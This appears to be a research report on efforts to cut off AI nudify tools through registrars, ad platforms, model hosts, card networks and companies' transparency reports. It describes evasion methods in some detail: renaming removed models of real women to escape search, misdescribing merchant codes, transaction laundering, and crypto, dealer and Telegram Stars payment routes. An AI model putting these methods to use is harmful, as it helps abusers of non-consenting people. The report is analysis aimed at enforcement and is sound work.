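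Campaigners have tried before to cut off a site through its delivery network. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, explains that the campaign against the harassment forum Kiwi Farms targeted Cloudflare because the forum would be exposed to attacks without Cloudflare's protection. This kind of pressure works only if someone then attacks the site, which is usually a crime. The effect can also be temporary, as it was for Kiwi Farms, which replaced Cloudflare's protection with its own.

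A registrar may be able to do more damage to a popular nudify site. At the ten busiest sites in the institute's survey, 52.5% of visits were direct, such as those from people who typed the address or used a bookmark. Another 25% came from unpaid search results. If the registrar disabled the address, regular customers would have to find a new one, and the replacement would have to build up its search ranking.

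Operators can also prepare for removal. On Telegram, where users can make fake nudes by messaging automated accounts called bots, the institute found bots whose descriptions included instructions for customers in case Telegram removed the bot. Some linked to backup bots or to the operator's website. If those links still work after a removal, it may do little to disrupt the operator.

Suing the operators avoids relying on suppliers but is slow. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that the city's first suit, in August 2024, covered 16 websites. By February 2026, the city had sued the operators of 22 nudify tools in all. A month later, the institute found 181 sites.

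Neither supplier survey measured what happens to a site after a supplier acts against it. Researchers could save each site's icon, code and contact details before reporting it, then search every week for sites that match. They would also need a comparison group of similar, unreported sites, because nudify sites close or change addresses for other reasons too. This would show whether a site closed permanently after a removal, went offline for a few days or only changed its name.

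### Meta's advertisements for nudify tools

In June 2025, Meta promised to crack down on ads for nudify tools and sued the company behind a group of apps called CrushAI. Indicator found that Meta ran more than 25,000 such ads that year, but some ran before June, so Indicator's later counts are a better test of whether Meta kept its promise.

From September 10, Indicator counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 tools. In an update, it counted at least 4,431 ads that had appeared since December 4 for 13 websites and six apps. Google removed three of the apps from its store after Indicator contacted it. Apple did not answer questions about three related apps in its store.

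Researchers find these ads in Meta's public ad library, which includes ads that ran but not those Meta rejected. Their counts show that many ads got through, but not what share Meta caught or how many people saw each ad. Meta might have reduced the total audience by removing ads sooner, even if advertisers kept posting new ones.

Meta's systems may struggle to recognize a new nudify ad, but finding exact copies of one they have already rejected is much easier, so the repetition is harder to excuse. The September count averages more than 800 ads per tool. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found one ad posted over 600 times between April and July 2025, from pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures and identical text. Meta removed some of the ads the institute found because they broke its rules, but others appear to have run for months.

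The ads matter most for smaller tools. Display advertising brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites in the institute's survey. Indicator found that the popular services rely more on adult websites, online creators and returning customers. An effective ad ban would therefore do little to stop an established site, but it could make removals elsewhere more effective, because a site that returns under a new name has to find its customers again.

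Some ads led to services that failed to produce the promised nudes, which suggests that scammers were imitating real nudify services. Meta would be right to remove those ads too, but an auditor should not assume that every advertiser offers a working tool.

Nudify services can also promote themselves without buying ads. The institute cites Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, which found about 45,000 probably automated or inauthentic accounts promoting one service on X. Indicator reports that X sold a verification badge to another popular tool.

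### Models of real people

Some people make fake nudes on their own computers using models from sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. They often add a LoRA, a small file that adapts a general image model to reproduce a particular person or style. Someone with a good graphics card can make a LoRA in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photos.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected information on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. The tag also covered people who were not famous, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

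The researchers also labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image models, by reading their names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. These models made up 18% of the sampled models on Civitai and 4% of those on Hugging Face. The sample excluded rarely downloaded models.

The researchers did not run the models, for ethical reasons, so the study doesn't show how many could make convincing nudes or how people used them. Of the celebrity models, 4,998 had the tag "sexy" but only 77 had "nude", perhaps because uploaders avoided words that would give them away.

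Whether the models broke the rules depends on the site. The paper's abstract says that they violated the terms of service, but in their detailed account of Civitai's policy, Hawkins and colleagues concluded that many models went against the intent of the rules without breaking their wording. Civitai prohibited "portraying people in any mature or suggestive context", but the policy focused on images visible on the site. A model could comply if its sample images showed the woman fully clothed, even if users downloaded it to make nudes.

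Hugging Face's policy appeared stricter. Hawkins and colleagues quote its ban on "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and none of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent. But when 404 Media read the policy in July 2025, it found nothing that explicitly forbade models of real people. The wording may have changed, or the researchers and 404 Media may disagree about whether a model counts as content.

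Hugging Face itself has applied its rules to such models. When it removed the singing models of Xi Jinping, it also cited its ban on impersonation without consent. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, which suggests that the company was responding to particular cases rather than searching for every model that broke the rule.

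Civitai enforced another rule much better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic images of children, which the site banned. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. The company could evidently check uploads when it prioritized a rule.

Banning the most frequent uploaders could also have slowed new uploads, at least until those users opened new accounts. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, although about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

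### What happened to the removed models

In May 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had already begun organizing on Discord to save copies, and Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that by July, users had uploaded copies of more than 5,000 such models to the site. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The method in *Deepfakes on Demand* would also have missed them, because it relied on names and descriptions.

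404 Media matched the copies by their hashes, or digital fingerprints. Two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had recorded the hashes of models that Civitai deleted. The reporter entered their data into an archive website built by the people saving the models, which linked to the copies on Hugging Face. A matching hash is strong evidence that a deleted model has reappeared because it identifies the file itself, regardless of its name or uploader.

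Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and roughly a tenth had resurfaced on Hugging Face within about two months. The true share may have been higher, since the archive was still growing and users could have posted other copies elsewhere. Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies by comparing uploads with Civitai's list of hashes. An uploader can defeat that check by altering a file slightly, but it would stop software that uploads thousands of unchanged files.

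*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 98.7% of the links to sexual image models that users shared on the forum 4chan led to a single public archive. Of the archive's models, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. Sixty-three percent had disappeared from their original site at least once but remained available through other links.

People on 4chan share links that work, so the sample leaves out models that disappeared for good, and the 63% is not the share of all removed models that come back. The study is still a good reason to check models before publication, because users can copy a model that is online only briefly. Later removal helps with casual users, since someone who searches Hugging Face for an actress's name won't find a file called "Test model", but it does much less to stop someone who knows about the archive.

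### Tools that run on Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, which let people run AI tools in a web browser without downloading them. The company has more control over a Space than over a downloaded file, because it can shut down a Space running on its servers.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, using a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed signs of checking their output for banned content, and none checked users' requests or uploaded pictures. They then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated photo of a woman, and seven removed her clothes.

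To learn what people ask for, researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize someone in a photo, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognizable individuals. Celebrities dominate the ready-made models on Civitai, but a tool that needs only one photo can be used to abuse anyone in the same way.

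The 73% isn't necessarily a lower bound, though the researchers call it one because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual tools. They did not record who sent each request, so a few persistent users could have sent many of them, perhaps rewording a request each time they saw the error. The pictures may also have included people who don't exist. Even so, most requests to an ordinary-looking editor were of this kind, so a host can hardly treat this misuse as a remote possibility.

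Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. In a letter to Hugging Face published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards. She added that it had reportedly said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

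That may be true, since outside developers build the Spaces in different ways. But Hugging Face doesn't need to read every request to find a Space that makes nudes. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can produce such images. Hugging Face could run a similar test on popular image editors and suspend any that make nudes until their developers add a filter. It would have to repeat the test whenever a developer updates an editor.

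## Payment companies: too little enforcement and too much

A nudify site that loses its web host can rent servers elsewhere, but it can't make money without a way to collect payments. Visa and Mastercard have rules that should keep most such sites off their networks, yet researchers still find card logos and payment companies' names on many of these sites. Sellers of lawful adult material have also lost customers or income because of the same rules.

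### How a card rule reaches a merchant

Visa and Mastercard run the networks that carry card payments between banks. Merchants usually join a network through an acquirer, the merchant's bank, which is responsible to the network for what the merchant sells. A payment processor such as Stripe often sits between the merchant and the acquirer, and signs up many small merchants through its own arrangement with the acquirer.

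Each company passes the network's rules to the next by contract. For example, Visa (2023) requires acquirers to reserve Visa's right to limit or end any merchant's agreement. Visa also holds the acquirer responsible for overseeing its merchants and agents, and for any losses they incur.

Rule 5.12.7 of Mastercard's rulebook (Mastercard, 2026) bans illegal sales and any sale that Mastercard, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", thinks may damage its brand. Mastercard counts selling an image that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value" as a violation, even if the image is AI-generated. One of its examples is "the unauthorized synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness", which fits what a nudify tool sells.

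If a merchant breaks this rule, Mastercard can charge the acquirer $200,000. An acquirer that proves the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice can pay less, at $2,500 a day. Mastercard may also order an audit at the acquirer's expense and put the merchant on a list that acquirers check before they accept new customers.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) describes how Mastercard handles a suspected violation by a merchant. Mastercard receives a tip from the police, a rightsholder or a member of the public, or finds the violation itself. It confirms that the merchant accepts Mastercard and notifies the acquirer, which normally has five business days to send its contract with the merchant, the web addresses it approved and the merchant's monthly sales. Mastercard then decides on the penalty, which it may reduce if the acquirer pays an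 approved firm to monitor its merchants. The table shows what a $200,000 penalty could become.

| What happened | Acquirer with full monitoring | Acquirer without it |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer's side found the violation and ended it before Mastercard noticed | $0 | $0 |
| Mastercard found it, and it ended within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found it, and it continued for longer | $200,000 | $200,000 |

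These discounts address one reason a supplier may prefer not to look for violations, because an acquirer that looks and misses something pays less than one that never looked. The monitoring firm must also check members-only pages, where a site might hide material from the public.

### What adult merchants have to do

Both networks allow pornography but treat online sellers of it as high-risk. Visa puts them in the top tier of its risk programme, along with escort services, gambling and pharmacies. An acquirer must get Visa's approval for that specific category, register each merchant and its web addresses, and certify every year that the merchant follows the rules. Visa has since tightened its standards for adult merchants, according to LegitScript's *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*.

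Mastercard charges the acquirer $500 a year for each registered adult merchant. If users can upload or generate content, the merchant must verify their identity and review everything before publication. Its contract with those users must require them to keep written consent from everyone depicted, with separate consent for appearing in the content, for its distribution and, where relevant, for downloads. The merchant must resolve complaints within seven business days and let anyone depicted ask for the content to be removed.

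Payment processors such as CCBill do some of this work. CCBill's *Visa Integrity Risk Program (VIRP)* describes a complaint form that merchants can put on their sites. CCBill checks each complaint against Visa's rules, asks the merchant to remove any violating material and reports the result to the acquirer.

A nudify tool could comply if it let people undress only pictures of themselves or of someone who had agreed in writing. Few seem to do this. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 nudify sites and found that only half mentioned the consent of the person in the photo and none verified it. An operator who registered honestly would have to turn away most of the site's intended customers, and so has good reason to register as something else.

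### How a merchant hides what it sells

The simplest way to avoid the rules for adult sellers is to misdescribe the business. Every merchant has a four-digit code for its type of business, and Mastercard requires online adult sellers to use one of two codes. A nudify site that calls itself photo-editing software gets a different one. Its sales also look like any small software purchase. Gibson and colleagues found an average price of 31 cents per image on the cheapest paid plans, so a customer could make about 30 fake nudes for $10.

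Another method is transaction laundering, in which a merchant sends one site's payments through an account approved for another. Suppose an operator opens an account for a site that sells phone wallpapers. When a customer buys credits on the operator's nudify site, the checkout page charges the card through the wallpaper account. The acquirer can inspect the wallpaper site repeatedly and find nothing wrong. To counter this, Mastercard requires acquirers to record every web address from which a merchant may submit payments, but someone still has to discover any unlisted address a merchant uses.

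Since July 24, 2026, Mastercard has required acquirers to do more checks. Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* explains that they must scan every new merchant's website and look for signs of transaction laundering before they process its first payment. If certain warning signs appear later, such as a drop in the share of payments that banks approve, they must investigate within 72 hours. Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* adds that acquirers must cut a merchant off immediately if they confirm a scam.

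The first scan might catch a careless nudify operator. The later checks will probably help less, because Mastercard designed them to find merchants who cheat their customers. Buyers have little reason to complain to their banks about a nudify site that delivers what it promises. The woman in the picture has good reason to complain, but she isn't the cardholder and may not know about the payment.

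### Payment traces on nudify sites

Two studies have recorded how nudify sites appear to take payments. Gibson and colleagues went through each site as a customer would, up to the point of paying. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran an automated scan of the 181 sites whose web suppliers it had traced.

| | Gibson and colleagues | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 20 | 181 |
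| Date | July 2024 | March 2026 |
| What they recorded | Payment options offered to customers | Names, logos and scripts of payment companies |
| Card payments | 7 sites | Visa on 19, Mastercard on 14 |
| PayPal | 8 | 20 |
| Square | Not listed | 39 |
| Stripe | Not listed | 25 mentions and 2 scripts |
| Cryptocurrency | 17, of which 5 took nothing else | 24, of which 20 showed a wallet address |

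These figures don't prove that a site had an account with the company named. Anyone can copy a Visa logo onto a web page, and operators have a motive to do so because a familiar logo reassures customers. A processor's name may be left over from a template or from an account that the processor has closed. Only two of the Stripe traces were scripts, which suggest that someone tried to connect the site to Stripe. The count for Square may also be inflated because, on a site that edits pictures, "square" can describe their shape.

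The scan could also miss payment methods. Only 154 of the 181 sites responded to it normally, and some sites create a new cryptocurrency address for each purchase, which an automated scan doesn't detect. These limits probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' figures for cryptocurrency (85% of sites against 13%), so the difference isn't evidence that operators have gone back to cards.

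A test purchase would be the best proof, because the card statement would show a merchant's name and the network could look up the acquirer behind it. The institute avoided paying the operators, but Visa or Mastercard could buy the cheapest package on all 181 sites for a few thousand dollars at most.

### When "pay by card" means cryptocurrency

The institute followed the payment pages of 28 of the busier sites by hand as far as the processor and found that card options led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees what looks like a normal Visa checkout, but the site receives cryptocurrency.

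If the intermediary sells the customer cryptocurrency and forwards it to the site, the bank may see only a purchase from a currency exchange. Both networks allow such exchanges and require acquirers to register them. A nudify site paid this way needs no acquirer of its own, so there may be no bank for Mastercard to fine over what the site sells. The networks would have to hold the intermediary responsible for where it sends the money.

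One of the 28 sites, with more than a million visits a month, accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and also used go-betweens it called "dealers". A customer paid a dealer through Venmo, Cash App, Zelle or Revolut, and the dealer passed the money on, presumably after taking a cut. The operators recruited dealers through a public Google form that promised $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Each sale would appear in the payment app as one person sending money to another.

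Telegram has its own currency, Stars, which users can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, and many nudify bots on Telegram accepted only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google process the payment to Telegram but may not know which bot receives the Stars. Telegram runs both the currency and the bots, so it is in the best position to stop these sales.

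Operators seem to prefer cryptocurrency. Four of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied gave customers 10–20% off for paying with it. But the discounts suggest that many customers would rather pay another way, so a site that could no longer take cards would probably lose some sales even if it stayed open.

These sites also use cryptocurrency to pay the people who advertise them. Eight of the 20 sites in the earlier study had affiliate programmes, which give promoters a share of what their referrals spend, and six of the eight disclosed shares of 25% to 50%. One site in the institute's survey claimed to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million, at rates of up to 40%. If so, affiliates had brought it at least $6.5 million in sales. Card networks have little control over these promoters because the sites don't pay their commissions by card.

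### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai, the model-sharing site, was much easier for payment companies to find. It operated openly and sold credits that users could spend to generate images, including explicit ones. Stripe's rules exclude pornography, and any processor with similar rules had grounds to object from the start.

In November 2023, 404 Media reported that Civitai had introduced "bounties", which let users offer credits to whoever made the best model of a chosen subject. Some users requested models of real people, including women who weren't public figures. Civitai kept allowing models of real people for another year and a half.

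Civitai then tightened its rules under pressure from payment companies. In April 2025, it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, citing those companies' requirements. In May, 404 Media reported that the site's card processor was dropping it anyway. Civitai said the processor did not want to support a platform with explicit AI-generated material, even if it was legal. Within days, Civitai banned all models of real people.

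The timing suggests that losing card payments led Civitai to act when bad publicity had not. But Civitai also cited new laws, and President Trump had signed a federal law against non-consensual intimate images that same week, so payment pressure may not have been the only cause. The processor's objection was also much broader than the abuse, applying equally to explicit pictures of invented characters, which harm no identifiable person.

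### The attorneys general write to the payment companies

Forty-seven State Attorneys General (2025), including those of three US territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple on August 22 about fake intimate images. They asked each company to describe how it found and cut off sellers of such images and the tools that make them, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to search for these sellers, not just respond to reports.

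As a precedent, they cited Mastercard's December 2020 decision to stop processing payments for Pornhub over unlawful videos. They also welcomed recent action by some payment companies, citing 404 Media's report on Civitai among others.

The attorneys general set no deadline, threatened no penalty and did not ask the companies to publish their answers. They also didn't request information such as how many merchants each company had removed and how it had found them, so even a detailed reply would mostly describe policies. The letter's evidence that sellers used these companies included logos on the sellers' web pages, and a company could fairly dispute that evidence.

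Seven months later, the institute still found the names of several of these companies on nudify sites. This doesn't show that the companies ignored the letter, because nobody had run the same scan beforehand and many of the names may not have reflected working payment options.

### Steam and itch.io remove adult games

In July 2025, two large online game stores restricted adult games because of payment companies. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged the companies to stop processing payments for stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for computer games, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed some adult games. A week later, itch.io, a store popular with small developers, hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, said the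 site had to act quickly so it could keep taking payments.

Itch.io's measure hid far more than the games that Collective Shout had complained about. It also hid works by developers whom nobody had accused of anything, including some free works. The site later restored free adult works to its search results while it looked for processors willing to handle the paid ones.

Mastercard denied responsibility. It said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game stores, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, responded that Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their banks but not directly with Valve, even though Valve had asked it to. When Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell legal games, they rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

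Both accounts can be true. Mastercard may never have looked at a single game, because the processors and banks had to guess what it would find unacceptable. But its claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with its rule, which lets it forbid lawful sales it thinks would damage its brand. The penalties give processors a reason to read that rule cautiously.

### The ACLU's complaint

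Adult performers had described the same problem earlier. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) with sex worker organizations and others. They asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Mastercard's 2021 adult-content rules. They argued that the rules were an unfair business practice because they caused serious harm that performers couldn't avoid, and Mastercard had shown no benefit that outweighed it.

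The complaint describes how companies further down the chain apply a vague rule more strictly. Mastercard forbids merchants to sell illegal content or to give the impression that they do. Processors and websites can't be sure what gives that impression, so they remove lawful scenes that might. Some sites took down videos from before the rules applied. Large sites can't practically review every upload by hand, and the ACLU argues that automated tools often mistake lawful material for illegal.

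The complaint cites a survey of 105 adult creators in which 90% reported at least one harm from the rules, such as a closed account, deleted content or interrupted payments. The survey is good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur, but not of how common they are. Creators who had lost income had more reason to answer, and some may have blamed Mastercard for decisions that a website would have made anyway.

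Mastercard's consent and identity checks are easier to defend than its vague wording. Gibson and colleagues recommend similar checks to allow consensual uses of nudify tools while stopping abuse, though they warn that a company would have to store sensitive identity documents. Performers may reasonably find the checks burdensome, but the checks give some protection to people who never agreed to appear. A ban on anything that looks illegal protects those people much less, since it can remove a scene between consenting actors and leave up a convincing fake.

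### Why the same system fails in both directions

An acquirer can act only on what it knows about a merchant. A lawful adult site declares its true business, registers its web addresses and pays the fees, so the acquirer can find it in a list. A nudify site that claims to sell photo software isn't on that list. When the network or a campaign group demands action against sexual content, the acquirer can put pressure on the adult site immediately, but it has to investigate to find the nudify site.

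The penalties give acquirers a reason to drop small merchants on slight suspicion. Suppose an acquirer earns 2% of a merchant's sales and faces a possible $200,000 penalty. A site that sells $5 million a year brings in $100,000, so the acquirer might keep it even if the chance of a penalty were 40%. A site that sells $100,000 a year brings in only $2,000, so the acquirer would lose money on average if the chance exceeded 1%. It would therefore have reason to drop the small site even if the site was 98% likely to be blameless. Mastercard's schedule includes no penalty for cutting off a lawful merchant by mistake.

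The possible penalty for a hidden nudify site is just as large, but the acquirer doesn't know which merchant to drop. The penalty can only encourage the acquirer to search, and Mastercard's discounts for monitoring help with that. The discounts don't help when the site takes payment through a cryptocurrency exchange, a dealer's Venmo account or Telegram Stars, because it then has no acquirer that could search.

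Complaints also make action against visible merchants more likely. Anyone can browse Steam, take a screenshot of an offensive game and send it to Visa. But someone reporting a nudify site may have to buy something from it to find out which payment company to complain to.

Mastercard could reduce both errors by separating its ban on unauthorized fakes of real people from its general power to protect the brand. Its investigators could make test purchases on sites that advertise AI undressing and trace the payments to the acquirer or exchange. For lawful adult material, Mastercard could require a processor to name the product and the specific rule before restricting a merchant. Under that requirement, Valve would have known which games it had to defend.

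## What companies' transparency reports show

Tests and supplier traces find violations that a company missed, but they rarely show the ones it caught. Some companies publish transparency reports with figures on the violations they caught. These figures show that the companies enforce their policies, sometimes on a very large scale, but not what share of the abuse they catch.

### Anthropic's ban counts

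Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period, along with appeals and reversals. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than ten times as many for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate |
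|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans. If everyone whom Anthropic banned by mistake in early 2026 appealed and won, the 42,000 reversals were all of its mistakes, or 0.4% of bans. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably in between, because innocent users have more reason to appeal but some won't bother. Even this range depends on how Anthropic decided the appeals, and it may have rejected some good ones and given some offenders a second chance.

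The overturn rate more than tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The mix of bans may also have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.4 million of the latest bans were for misuse, and that users appealed 50,000 of them and won 3.3%, as in the previous period. Suppose the other 10 million were for using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and that users won 11.6% of 348,000 appeals by proving where they lived. The overall rate would be 10.6%, even though Anthropic judged misuse as well as before.

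A rise in bans in Anthropic's reports needn't mean more misuse or better detection, because the reports now cover more than misuse. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its usage policy. In the next report, Anthropic (2026) also included breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions.

But the new wording alone can't explain the latest jump, because the reports for the last two periods both use it and the total rose almost eightfold between them. Anthropic may have gained users, enforced its region policy more strictly or caught groups that open accounts in bulk. Its reports don't break down the bans by reason or give the total number of accounts, so readers can't tell which.

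Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Someone who opens 50 accounts after repeated bans can add 50 to the total, while a business whose app serves thousands of people may add only one. A developer could therefore cut off every nudify app built on its model and barely change its total.

### Child safety reports

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives figures for government requests for user data and for child safety reports, but not for banned accounts.

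Both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organization that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. The 2024 figures below come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

| First half of | OpenAI: reports | OpenAI: pieces of content | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
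| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | – |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 613 pieces of content |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 15,079 reports |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of reports OpenAI made increased 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content in them increased only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and about one in 2025, so OpenAI may have changed how it divides material between reports. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or file and that it also counts follow-up reports, so the totals don't show how many offenders there were. They also don't show how often ChatGPT produced abuse material, because they include files that users uploaded and requests they made.

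Anthropic changed both its detection methods and the unit it counts. Until mid-2025 it relied on hash-matching, which finds only files that someone has already identified. It then added classifiers that can recognize new material. In the first half of 2026, hash-matching produced 12,614 reports, the classifier for new material produced 2,018, and concerns such as grooming or trafficking accounted for 193. The new classifier produced only about 13% of the total, so most of the growth must have other causes. The three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference.

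Anthropic says it runs these checks on its "first-party services". That wording leaves out customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud, and the counts don't show what those companies find.

Child safety reports are easier to verify than bans. The national center receives every report, so it could check a company's count against its own records, but no outside organization receives a record of each ban.

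### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report how they moderate content. Companies fill in standard templates that break down their actions by type of violation, how they found the violation and what they did about it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore publish this breakdown for part of their European business but not worldwide.

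| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–December 2025 | May–December 2025 |
| Services | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video tool Sora | Some features of Claude.ai |
| A peculiarity of the counts | Warnings count as suspensions | They include web addresses that a search supplier blocked for Anthropic |

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does not list the interface businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. If OpenAI cut off a European toymaker, as it did with FoloToy in Singapore, the case might not appear in the report.

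The scope of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower still. The blocked web addresses suggest that it covers Claude's web search, among other features. Anthropic comments that the template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". That is fair, because lawmakers were thinking mainly of social networks and marketplaces, where people post material for others to see. A low count may therefore reflect the limits of the law rather than a lack of misuse.

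OpenAI's notes show that its numbers are easy to misread. If OpenAI removes a file and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. It also records warnings as suspensions, so some users counted as suspended never lost access. It sorts complaints by what the complainant alleged, even if its reviewers later found a different violation or none.

The response times also need careful reading. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for each type of violation and reports the median of those medians, ignoring how many complaints each type received. If it typically answered 1,000 complaints of one type within an hour, ten of a second type in 50 hours and ten of a third type in 100 hours, it would report 50 hours for the category, even though it answered nearly all the complaints in about an hour. OpenAI also measures the time from when someone complains, so even an accurate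 median doesn't show how long the violation had lasted.

OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the DSA in 2025 to act against illegal content or provide information. It therefore acted against content in these services only because of its own checks or complaints from users and others.

### Google, Apple, Microsoft and the card networks

Google publishes an *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) for its largest services and also reports on advertising. According to its *Ads Safety Report*, Google took action in 2025 against more than 480 million pages on websites that carry its ads. A large supplier can evidently report enforcement by rule, since the report lists more than 409 million pages for sexual content, 12.8 million for weapons sales and 2 million for malware.

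Google reports a "Detection Rate" of more than 97%, which is the share of the 480 million caught pages that its AI systems helped to catch. The rate excludes violating pages that nobody caught, so Google may have found almost all the violating pages or only a small part of them.

Google's advertising figures are another example of a count falling while enforcement became stricter. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Google blocked 8.3 billion ads in 2025, 63% more than the year before, but suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, 36% fewer. Google says it made 80% fewer wrongful suspensions because it now verifies more advertisers and judges ads more precisely. If so, suspensions fell partly because Google made fewer mistakes. The claim would be easier to assess if Google had also said how many wrongful suspensions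 there were and how it identified them.

Google reveals less about the misuse of its AI models. People can report abuse of its Gemini models through a form, but the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models notes that Google did not explain how quickly it responds or whether it discloses the results. Google also publishes its child safety reports but doesn't specify what share of them involve AI, according to Ars Technica.

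Apple's figure of 193,000 terminated developer accounts in 2025 has the same weakness as Anthropic's ban total, because it doesn't show how many of those developers made nudify apps. For a card network, the equivalent figure would be the number of merchants that lost their accounts under each rule. Mastercard handles penalties with the acquirer, so the public may never learn that a nudify site can no longer take card payments, or why.

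### The Transparency Index

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. Five questions concern usage policies, including one on enforcement methods and one on enforcement statistics. A company can also earn either of those two points by admitting that it does nothing, so the scores measure openness, not enforcement.

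The Index gives each company's total for the five usage-policy questions. All 13 companies scored on the two questions about who may use the model and for what, so the rest of each total must come from the two questions about enforcement and one about regional differences. This narrows down the companies' enforcement scores, and the individual reports on Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta show their exact scores.

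| Company | Usage-policy score (out of 5) | Points on the two enforcement questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Both |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | 4 | One or both |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 3 | One at most |
| OpenAI | 3 | Neither |
| Meta | 2 | Neither |

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic earned the statistics point by publishing its numbers of bans, appeals and reversals for the first half of 2025. The researchers' example of a good answer was a quarterly report of violations for each category of banned use. Anthropic had published nothing that detailed, so a company can earn the point without outsiders being able to tell which rules it enforces.

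OpenAI's zero for its enforcement methods looks harsh. When asked about those methods in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company says only that its model can refuse to make an image, but under another question it describes live monitoring that can trigger "targeted account-level enforcement". OpenAI has since published a fuller list of its methods and would probably earn the point today. Its zero for statistics is harder to excuse, because the company took part in the Index but didn't answer the question about them.

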